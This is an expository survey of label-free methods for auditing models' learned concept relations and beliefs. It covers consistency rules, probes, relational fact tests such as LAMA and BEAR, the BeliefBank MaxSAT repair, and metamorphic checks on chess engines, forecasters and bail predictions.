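# Auditing what a model has learned about how concepts relate, without labelled failures

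## What is audited, and against what

A machine-learning model that learns to recognise or describe things also learns how those things relate to one another. It may treat a sparrow as a kind of bird, an oak as closer to a maple than to a shark, and a statement as incompatible with its negation. Auditors usually run a model on examples that people have already labelled and count the errors. An auditor of relations has no labelled examples of failure, so they look for conflicts, either among the relations the model has learned or between those relations and ones that people hold to be true, and treat each conflict as a possible sign of a fault.

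It is often unclear whether a conflict between the model and the reference is a mistake by the model. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. The biological grouping that came with its dataset puts sharks among the fish and the other two among aquatic mammals. A zoologist would call the classifier's confusion a mistake, but someone sorting small, blurry photographs by eye might well put the three animals together.

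### Concepts, relations and beliefs

A concept is a category or property that a model or a person can apply to inputs, such as "bird", "toxic" or "true". A relation is a link between concepts or between statements, such as is-a (sparrow and bird), part-of (wheel and car), negation, entailment or similarity.

A model can learn a relation that its training data never states. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes a training set built to isolate this. Every sentence gives an invented entity one of its properties, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", and no sentence names a category, so the taxonomy exists only in the pattern of which entities share which properties. The experimenters then give one entity a new property, withhold that property from its sibling, and measure the probability the language model assigns to the sibling having it. Properties of entities from other categories serve as controls.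 In this design, even "is an animal" is a property that a group of entities shares.

Belief is harder to define. In a model it means information that works as the model's estimate of whether something is true. Whether models have beliefs in this sense is partly an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested it by asking language models for 16 different responses to each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder fitted one hidden number per case, inferred it from some of the responses, and checked whether it predicted the rest. For the most capable models, it put the remaining responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker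 models. The results are good support for using the word "belief" in a practical sense, though Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open.

They also had two models reason about a case several times and sampled probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An auditor who gets contradictory answers in separate conversations may therefore be seeing two short-lived beliefs rather than one incoherent one.

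Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and a probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from them. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about. They want a representation to meet four criteria, each a matter of degree, before they call it belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to have true beliefs, cohere across rephrasings and logical combinations, work the same way in every subject area,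 and help determine the output.

The standard reason for looking inside a model instead of just asking it questions is that training does not reward truth itself (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*). A model that learns to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may output errors that the raters cannot detect. Keeping track of what is true can still help with either task, so the activations may carry the right answer even when the output is wrong.

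Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Inside-Out*. They took about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and collected candidate answers from three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each question they computed the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, first using the model's output probabilities and then using a probe on its activations. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, which a label-free auditor does not have.

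### Two references

An auditor can test a model's internal consistency by comparing its beliefs with one another under rules such as negation or transitivity. The auditor can also test the model's agreement with a human reference by comparing the relations it has learned with a human concept graph, which is a written network of concepts and their relations, such as the English lexical database WordNet or a classification of diseases. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

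| Statement | Biology | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All whales are mammals | True | Rejects | Accepts |
| All mammals breathe with lungs | True | Accepts | Accepts |
| All whales breathe with lungs | True | Rejects | Rejects |
| Whales breathe through gills | False | Accepts | Rejects |

Model A gets three of the four statements wrong, but its answers are consistent. Model B gets only the third wrong, but its answers contradict each other because it accepts the first two statements, which entail the third. An auditor who knew logic but no zoology would pass A and flag B, and wouldn't know how to repair B. Accepting the third statement would make all of B's answers correct. Rejecting either of the first two would also remove the contradiction, but would add a second error.

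Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, offer a measure that covers both references. Let A be the set of relations that a model asserts among some objects, for instance which of two events came first, and let C be the relations that the auditor takes as settled. The score is

I(A; C) = min |A \ B| / |M|,

where M is the set of all ordered pairs of objects and the minimum runs over every consistent set B that contains C. In words, it is the smallest share of the model's assertions that one would have to give up to make the rest fit together and fit C. If C is empty, the score measures pure inconsistency. If C settles every relation, the score is the ordinary error rate. The auditor can also stop anywhere between the two, by deciding how much to take for granted.

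Lin and colleagues tested 12 models and found that none was fully consistent. With C empty, GPT-4o scored from about 1% to 14% on three sets of dates, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored around 25%. In a family-tree task, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones probably contradict themselves less, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues imagine one that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre, without ever contradicting itself.

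Real models make stable errors too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and separated the errors that came back every time from those that varied. In the Qwen and Llama families, the varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while the repeated ones held steady or rose slightly. A detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Repeating an answer is a weaker kind of consistency than obeying logical rules, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that as models improve, comparing a model with itself will tend to miss a growing share of its remaining errors. An outside reference helps, and it can be another model. Llama3.1-70B repeated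 the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

### The argument for auditing without labels

The case for a label-free audit rests on three premises:

1. People know some relations between answers even where they do not know the answers.
2. An auditor can read the relations that a model has learned.
3. A conflict among those relations, or between them and the relations people know, indicates a fault in the model.

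If all three hold, an auditor can find faults without knowing a single right answer.

The premise about known relations is the safest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's probabilities for the two should sum to one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*: if inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then their true answers, whatever those are, stand in a relation Q. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, in which software engineers check whether a relation holds across several runs of a program. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure would have proved at least one of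 the two forecasts wrong, but not shown which. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that have no exceptions, so any violation of those rules is a real error, and they accept that they will miss other errors. They apply their checks to chess engines, event forecasters and bail decisions.

Reading a model's relations is easy when the auditor only cares about outputs, as in tests of relational facts, where the model answers questions. Reading them from activations is much harder. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, searches activations for a property that flips between a statement and its negation, and the experiments challenging it test how many properties besides truth also flip. Negation is also the main test for truth probes and for relation decoders, which try to recover a relation such as "capital of" from activations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that probes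 with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60% once the dataset included negated sentences. An auditor who trusted those probes would have attributed contradictions to the model that the probes had introduced.

The step most open to dispute is inferring a fault from a conflict. Comparing a model's confusions with a human concept graph tests this inference, and so do models that rely on a concept missing from the human list. The hardest test is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess without human games and may hold correct ideas that human players lack. Labelling by mutual coherence, in which a model picks the set of labels that fit together best, needs the stronger assumption that the absence of conflict indicates truth, and Model A is a counterexample to that as a general rule.

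### Four explanations of a mismatch

When the relations a model has learned between concepts differ from those the auditor expected, the model may be wrong. For example, a classifier's task may require it to tell fish from mammals, and it may have failed to learn how.

The method used to measure the model's concept relations may be wrong instead. Boggust and colleagues infer these relations from output probabilities, assuming that a model confuses concepts it represents as similar. They call the outputs a proxy for internal representations, and note that the method gets little information when a model is confident and correct. A network could in principle represent sharks and dolphins very differently in its activations and still split its output probability between them on a blurred image.

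The fault can also lie in the human reference, which may contain an error or make distinctions that are too coarse. CIFAR-100, the dataset behind the shark example, has exactly five classes in every higher-level group, and Boggust and colleagues attribute its two rather arbitrary groups of vehicles to that constraint. Mixing those two groups is therefore only a minor error in a model.

Finally, the model may use a different but legitimate grouping. Sharks, whales and dolphins are all large ocean animals, and gills and blowholes hardly show at 32 by 32 pixels. Boggust and colleagues think a visual grouping makes sense for a model trained only on images. Someone who needs biological categories should look for better training data, while someone who needs only visual ones could redraw the human graph.

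Some references leave fewer possible explanations for a mismatch than others. Hardly anyone disputes that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so if two sentences really are negations of each other and a model breaks that rule, the fault is almost certainly in the model or the instrument. When the reference is a concept graph, all four explanations remain possible, and the mismatch alone does not favour any of them.

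### What "label-free" leaves in

An audit without labelled failures still depends on people to choose the relations. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) present a framework that scores language models against logical formulas, and they state that an experiment's designers must supply those formulas.

The choice of rules can change the result a good deal, because some rules are easy to satisfy by luck. Two statements that can each be true or false have four possible combinations. "At least one is true" holds in three of the four, "exactly one is true" in two, and "both are true" in one. Richardson and colleagues measure how informative a rule is by the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, which gives about 0.4, 1 and 2 bits for these three rules. They also correct a model's score for luck. The corrected score is (p − p₀)/(1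 − p₀), where p is the probability that the model satisfies the rule and p₀ is the share of combinations that satisfy it. Without a correction like this, an auditor could make almost any model look consistent by choosing rules that are easy to satisfy.

Measuring how well an audit works also usually requires labels. Burns and colleagues fitted their method without labels but needed datasets with known answers to report its accuracy.

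Concept graphs bring in a different kind of human judgement. They record the knowledge that a profession has formalised, and Boggust and colleagues warn that they leave out tacit knowledge and may favour dominant views. In medicine, an auditor could compare a model with a governing body's standards, one hospital's practice or a single clinician's way of grouping illnesses, and the same model might match one and conflict with another.

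## Tests of relational facts and contradictions among them

An auditor can compare a language model's relations with a human reference by writing a sentence that states a relation, leaving out a word, and seeing how the model fills the gap. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) made this into a standard test called LAMA. The test uses triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They come from Wikipedia, the fact database Wikidata, and ConceptNet, a network of common-sense relations. Each relation has one template, which turns this triple into "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and a higher rank for "Florence" is better evidence that it has stored the fact.

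BERT-large, a model that Google trained to restore missing words in text, performed best. On 305 quiz questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences, it had the right word among its first ten guesses 57.1% of the time. A database built by a relation-extraction program trained on labelled examples reached 63.5%. BERT did very poorly on relations where each side can have several correct partners, such as which countries border each other.

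LAMA needs an answer key, so it is not a label-free audit. It is relevant because a search for contradictions has to collect the model's answers in much the same way, and any weakness in how the auditor asks will show up as a contradiction.

### Asking the same thing in five ways

LAMA could only test answers that were a single vocabulary item. A successor, BEAR (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), uses a full sentence for each candidate answer instead of a gap to fill, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". The candidate whose sentence the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. BEAR holds 7,731 facts across 60 relations, with three equivalent templates for each relation.

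Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, increased the number of templates to five and tested 29 models. Gemma-7b and Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, with about 62% of the facts correct, while BERT-large scored 19%. The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, so these results don't show how accurate the leading systems of 2026 are.

Kissling and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They rescaled the probabilities of the candidate sentences to sum to one and took the largest as the model's confidence. Then they sorted the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With a single wording, the models were mostly overconfident. The average difference was 0.086 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.114 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.441 for RoBERTa-large, a relative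 of BERT.

The best estimate they found uses all five wordings:

C(ŷ) = (1/5) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ŷ] · cᵢ

Here ŷ is the final answer, yᵢ is the answer under wording i, cᵢ is the confidence in yᵢ, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers "Afghanistan" under three wordings, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "Iran" under the other two. The combined confidence in Afghanistan is 2.4/5, or 0.48, whereas an auditor using only the first wording would have recorded 0.9. With this estimate, the average difference fell to 0.048 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.144 for RoBERTa-large.

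Counting how many wordings agree works less well than the combined estimate. Kissling and colleagues compared the two using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. For Qwen3.5-9B, counting agreement scored 0.153 and the combined estimate 0.095. One likely reason is that a model that gives the same wrong answer under all five wordings still gets the highest possible agreement score.

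Adding wrong answer options made models under a billion parameters look better calibrated, because it lowered their confidence faster than their accuracy. Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge therefore depends on how the tester chose the options.

### "A robin is a bird" and "robins are flowers"

Small grammatical changes can hurt a model's performance more than a paraphrase does. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT still identifies is-a relations when nouns change from singular to plural. Earlier work had used 18 nouns, and BERT always ranked the correct category for them in its top five predictions. The 2020 paper uses 576 nouns and has BERT choose among nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable.

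BERT was correct for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular ("a robin is a ___"), 44.1% in the plural ("robins are ___"), and only 36.6% in both. It classed a car as a vehicle, but its first choice for "cars are ___" was "trees". Its first choice for "robins are ___" was "flowers".

As a control, Ravichander and colleagues also gave BERT the bare noun followed by a gap, with no words to express a relation. BERT scored 30.6% in the singular and 39.8% in the plural. Adding "is a" raised the singular score by 37 percentage points, while adding "are" raised the plural score by only about four. In the plural, then, BERT seems to have done little more than associate the noun with a nearby category.

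They also found that BERT scored 78.3% on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in exactly the form "[noun] is a [category]". They suspect that BERT was retrieving phrases from its training data. Their evidence fits that, but common pairs may simply be easier.

Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have retrieved a fact that theirs missed. Ravichander and colleagues worry about the opposite error, since success under one wording can suggest general knowledge that the model lacks. Someone who only wants to extract facts can look for the wording that works best, but an auditor needs answers that stay coherent across rephrasings, as Herrmann and Levinstein expect of a belief.

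If BERT produces both "a car is a vehicle" and "cars are trees", the second answer may reflect a prompt that BERT could not interpret rather than a conflicting belief. A search for contradictions can guard against this with little extra work by testing each relation with several phrasings before counting any conflict.

Some of the errors also came from the reference answers. Ravichander and colleagues examined a sample in which BERT could answer with any word. In 14% of cases, it gave a correct category that wasn't on the list of nine. In another 30%, it gave a very general one, often a part of speech, as in "an imaret is a noun" (an imaret is a kind of inn). Hanna and Mareček, in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, found that BERT could name categories with up to 57% accuracy, but they counted only one particular word as correct each time. An orange is both a fruit and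 a colour, so even a model that offered both words could score only half on it.

### Parts, opposites and synonyms, compared with people

A score of 57% is hard to interpret without a human score on the same task. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) gave the same gap sentences to 48 people and six models (two versions each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3, the largest with 70 billion parameters). The 10,507 sentences covered is-a, part-of, the reverses of both, opposites and synonyms. For each noun, Cao and colleagues accepted a set of answers, drawn largely from WordNet, which avoids the problem in the earlier orange example.

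They also tested whether the answers respect the logic of a relation. If hot is the opposite of cold, then cold is the opposite of hot, and the same symmetry holds for synonyms. For a pair of words w and v, the symmetry score is

μ = 1[v is among the top k answers for w] × 1[w is among the top k answers for v],

averaged over pairs and prompts. The pair counts only if each word leads to the other. Another measure, distinguishability, checks whether correct answers rank above words that stand in some other relation to the noun. For "a wall is a part of a ___", the words "building" and "house" should come before "arch", which is a part of a wall. With six relations there are 30 ordered pairs that a model could mix up.

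| Measure | People | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer correct, opposites | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| First answer correct, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | mostly around 0.30 |
| Symmetry, opposites (k = 5) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonyms (k = 5) | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Relation pairs told apart, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

People fall well short of a perfect score, partly because the reference is incomplete. About 12% of the words they gave were not in any of the accepted sets. People and all six models completed "a professor is a part of a ___" and similar prompts with "university", which the reference did not list. But such shared answers were rare, at about half a word per prompt or less, so gaps in the reference explain little of the difference in scores between people and models.

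The test format may explain more. Cao and colleagues told their participants to answer with nouns, but a model that continues a sentence gets no such instruction, and "larger" is a good continuation of "a wall is a part of a". The gap between participants and these models was real, but its size partly reflects how well an incomplete sentence conveys the task.

Is-a and part-of work in one direction only: a robin is a bird, but a bird is not a robin. A test of this asymmetry comes from Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, who read relations from activations instead of asking for words. Their probe takes the activation vectors e_w and e_v of two nouns and computes a score for each relation r,

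z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v,

where W_r is a matrix that the probe learns. The relation with the highest score is the prediction. To measure direction, they swapped the two nouns. A pair passes if the probe predicts the right relation in the original order and the reverse relation after the swap (for opposites and synonyms, the same relation both times). They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so that zero means no information about the relation.

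The highest score was 0.18, for is-a relations in Llama-3.1-8B. Part-of relations reached 0.07 and synonyms 0.02. The probe was also trained only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and tested on indirect ones, such as robin to animal. Llama's score stayed above 0.10 for nouns up to six steps apart and fell below zero at nine. Masking the nouns lowered Llama's score much more than scrambling the surrounding sentence did, which suggests the probe relied mostly on the nouns.

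The two methods give different results for opposites. Llama-3-8B does much better on opposites than on any other relation when it fills in gaps, but they are among the worst relations for the probe on its close successor, at 0.15 against 0.27 for part-of. The probe had only 137 pairs of opposites to learn from, compared with more than 3,500 pairs for is-a, so the low score may be due to the probe rather than the model. Cao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that opposites depend on particular pairs of words as much as on meaning. Either way, an auditor who used only one of the methods would have been misled about which relations this family of models handles poorly.

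### From wrong relations to wrong conclusions

A model that has one relation wrong can draw further false conclusions from it. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to combine rules in the prompt with what it had already learned. Given "a mammal has a belly button", the model had to decide whether a whale has one, though the prompt didn't say that whales are mammals. Talmor and colleagues then tested the model separately on the two unstated beliefs behind each question, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish.

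The model answered 99.7% of the questions correctly when both beliefs were right, 70.0% when one was wrong, and 13.0% when both were wrong. Stating the correct categories in the prompt wherever the model had them wrong raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%. When both beliefs were wrong, the model was mostly reasoning properly from false premises, so an audit's check of internal consistency could easily have missed the problem.

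Other errors do produce visible conflicts. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) quote an exchange in which a model said that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that it is the gas plants produce, and that the gas plants produce is green. They built a system to find and repair such conflicts without retraining the model.

The system first puts yes/no questions about animals and plants to a question-answering model called Macaw. It stores each answer as a sentence, a label and a confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). A second store holds rules with weights. Some are implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Others are exclusions, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the assignment of true and false to all the sentences that has the lowest total cost:

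cost = λ Σᵢ wᵢ · [answer i flipped] + Σ_c v_c · [rule c broken]

Here wᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, v_c is the weight of rule c, and λ sets how much the model's answers count relative to the rules. Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The penalty for flipping an answer increases with the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule increases with the rule's weight.

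Kassner and colleagues took 1,836 implications from ConceptNet and filtered them by hand. They added 776 exclusion rules, assuming that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy never overlap. They also included weaker reverse rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", to stop the solver from satisfying all the rules by marking every sentence false. They tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants.

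Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of "true" answers that are right with the share of true sentences that get a "true" answer. After all the questions, the solver had raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 69.3 to 85.8.

They also tried adding three of the model's earlier, related answers to the prompt before each new question. With "a swallow is not a fish" in the prompt, Macaw correctly answered that a swallow does not have gills. This method brought F1 to 79.5 alone and to 86.6 when combined with the solver. But an earlier wrong answer can cause a new error. With "a poodle is not a mammal" in the prompt, the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

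### What the solver flips

The gain in accuracy is large for a method that never looks up a fact, and it depends largely on the kind of errors Macaw made. The model accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. Nearly all its errors were therefore false sentences it had accepted, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and exclusion rules are well suited to removing these. For example, Macaw classed a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and other beliefs.

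The answer key also favoured the method. Kassner and colleagues labelled some sentences by hand and derived the rest using the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces. They call these labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions. The solver therefore moves answers towards the derived labels even where those labels are wrong, so some of the gain in F1 may not reflect more accurate answers.

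The system also used labels. Kassner and colleagues chose the rule weights by trying values on 1,072 labelled facts about seven other animals and plants, and tuned λ on separate data.

Suppose the solver has only one rule to work with, that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The rule has weight 1, and λ is also 1. The model assigns confidence 0.9 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a swallow is a fish".

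| Final beliefs | Cost of flips | Cost of broken rule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird and fish | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fish only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver correctly flips "a swallow is a fish". Now suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to "a whale is a fish" and 0.6 to "a whale is a mammal", with a similar rule that nothing is both. The numbers are the same as before, so the solver again flips the belief with the lower confidence, even though "a whale is a mammal" is true. The model's beliefs about whales are now consistent but wrong.

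Adding related beliefs can correct the error about the whale. Suppose the model also holds "a whale suckles its young" with confidence 0.5, and another rule of weight 1 is that fish don't suckle their young. Keeping "fish" now means flipping both other beliefs, for a total penalty of 1.1, while giving up "fish" carries a penalty of only 0.9. The solver therefore gives up "fish", even though the model holds that belief with more confidence than either of the true ones.

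The same calculation can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules link those properties to cats. Together, these rules outweighed a strong rule against a rat being a cat, so the solver changed the answer to say that it is one.

Better confidence estimates would help with some of these cases. An auditor could give the solver the model's average confidence over five wordings, as Kissling and colleagues recommend, which would lower the weight of any answer that changes with the phrasing. Averaging wouldn't help when a model calls a whale a fish in every wording, and the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected suggest that such mistakes are common.

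For an audit, the conflict is more useful than the repair. In the whale example, the solver changes the wrong belief, but the auditor can still use the broken rule to find the right pair of beliefs, and someone who knows about whales can quickly tell which one is false. Kassner and colleagues tried a version of this and had a person correct all the false beliefs, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone would account for.

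## Chess engines, forecasters and bail decisions checked by logical rules

Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for questions that have a right answer no person can supply, such as how good a chess position is when only a computer can evaluate it well, or whether an event will happen in 2035. A person who knows about whales can tell which of two conflicting beliefs about them is false, but nobody can do that for these questions.

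In their framework, if a relation P holds among the inputs, a relation Q must hold among the true answers. A model f is consistent with such a rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If a model's outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. To decide which output to reject, an auditor needs more information, such as the confidences that the BeliefBank solver weighs.

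A check is sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. Rules without exceptions give sound checks that are far from complete. An engine that scored every chess position as a draw would satisfy all the chess rules below, and a model that refused bail to everyone would satisfy the bail rule. A model can therefore pass every check and still be wrong. An auditor can catch more errors by using looser rules, but then a person has to vet each violation.

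### Four rules for a chess engine

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It searches ahead from a position and outputs the expected result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues tested it on four rules:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it does not change the value of the game.
- **Board transformation:** without pawns or castling, direction does not matter, so rotating or reflecting the board leaves the value unchanged.
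- **Position mirroring:** giving White Black's set-up and Black White's produces an equivalent position.
- **Recommended move:** playing the move that the engine considers best should leave its evaluation about the same.

The recommended-move rule holds only approximately. Uncertainty falls as a game nears its end, so even a good evaluation drifts by on the order of 1/N per move, where N is the number of half-moves left (a half-move is one player's turn). With 20 half-moves left, the drift is about 0.05.

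To test board transformations, the experimenters generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, applied seven transformations to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. They tested each of the other rules on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
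| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%) had a serious error. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move gave White a chance to mate, and Leela's estimate for Black dropped to zero after it. The rows are not strictly comparable. Taking the largest of seven differences raises the rate for board transformations, and some of the small differences after recommended moves are probably legitimate drift.

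Leela normally examined 400 nodes of its search tree per position in these tests. Examining eight times as many made violations of the recommended-move rule only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold.

Random sampling is also inefficient for finding the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that had produced the largest differences under rotation. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate of random sampling. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did, so auditors need different searches to measure how often a model errs and how large its errors can be.

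They also found violations of all four rules in Stockfish, another superhuman engine. But a violation need not come from a defect that a programmer would want to fix. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier test of Stockfish that had limited the search to ten half-moves and included random positions. They again found many violations, then tested 21,000 positions from real online games with a search of twenty half-moves. Averaged over a range of thresholds, only 3.4% of these positions violated one of the symmetry rules, and almost none did so by more than 0.3 of a pawn.

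Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, so a search that stops early follows different lines of play. For every position in a sample of 200 realistic ones, the violations stopped beyond some search depth. They call the behaviour "not a bug, but a feature". The check is still logically valid, because two different values for equivalent positions can't both be right. But Stockfish failed it because it hadn't searched deeply enough, not because it had learned anything false about symmetry.

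Language models can fail the same kind of rule because they misread the board. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to score 500 pawnless positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. The most consistent model gave scores within three pawns of each other for 10.6% of the pairs. In 1,324 answers about rotated positions, the models wrongly called a legal position illegal, often because they counted two kings on one side. They had misread the line of text that encoded the board, so the test shows little about how they would evaluate a position they had read correctly.

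### Forecasts and legal decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to one, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. Forecasts of some quantities should move in only one direction over time. For example, the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower. The forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

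| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than 20% of these strong violations. The high rates for Bayes' rule are partly due to scoring. Its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold, whereas a negation pair has to be off by 0.2. But the scoring can't explain why GPT-4 improved so much less on this rule than on the others.

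When GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model trained or prompted to satisfy one rule has become more consistent in general.

The first legal test used a BERT model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

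Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions using the records of 1,560 real suspects. They made ten variants of each record, five more serious and five less serious, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. The rule was that a more serious record should never lead to a more favourable decision. Earlier studies had asked about the risk of reoffending, but the rule might have exceptions there, because it is less certain that an extra crime always raises that risk. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked about bail instead.

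GPT-3.5-turbo broke the bail rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. In ten of these cases the model reversed its decision, and three of those reversals were from refusing bail to granting it. In the other 68, it moved to or from "undecided". Fluri and colleagues suspect that the rate is low because each record contains few facts, which lets a model apply a simple rule that is consistent but not necessarily legally correct.

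### Newer models and how auditors question them

Models still made inconsistent forecasts after 2023. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, access to news searches and asked it related questions in separate queries. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to one, but they had a mean squared error of 0.047, which corresponds to missing that total by roughly 0.2. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on rules about implication and mutual exclusion. Those rules linked the possible outcomes of a single event, which may be easier to keep consistent than answers to separate questions.

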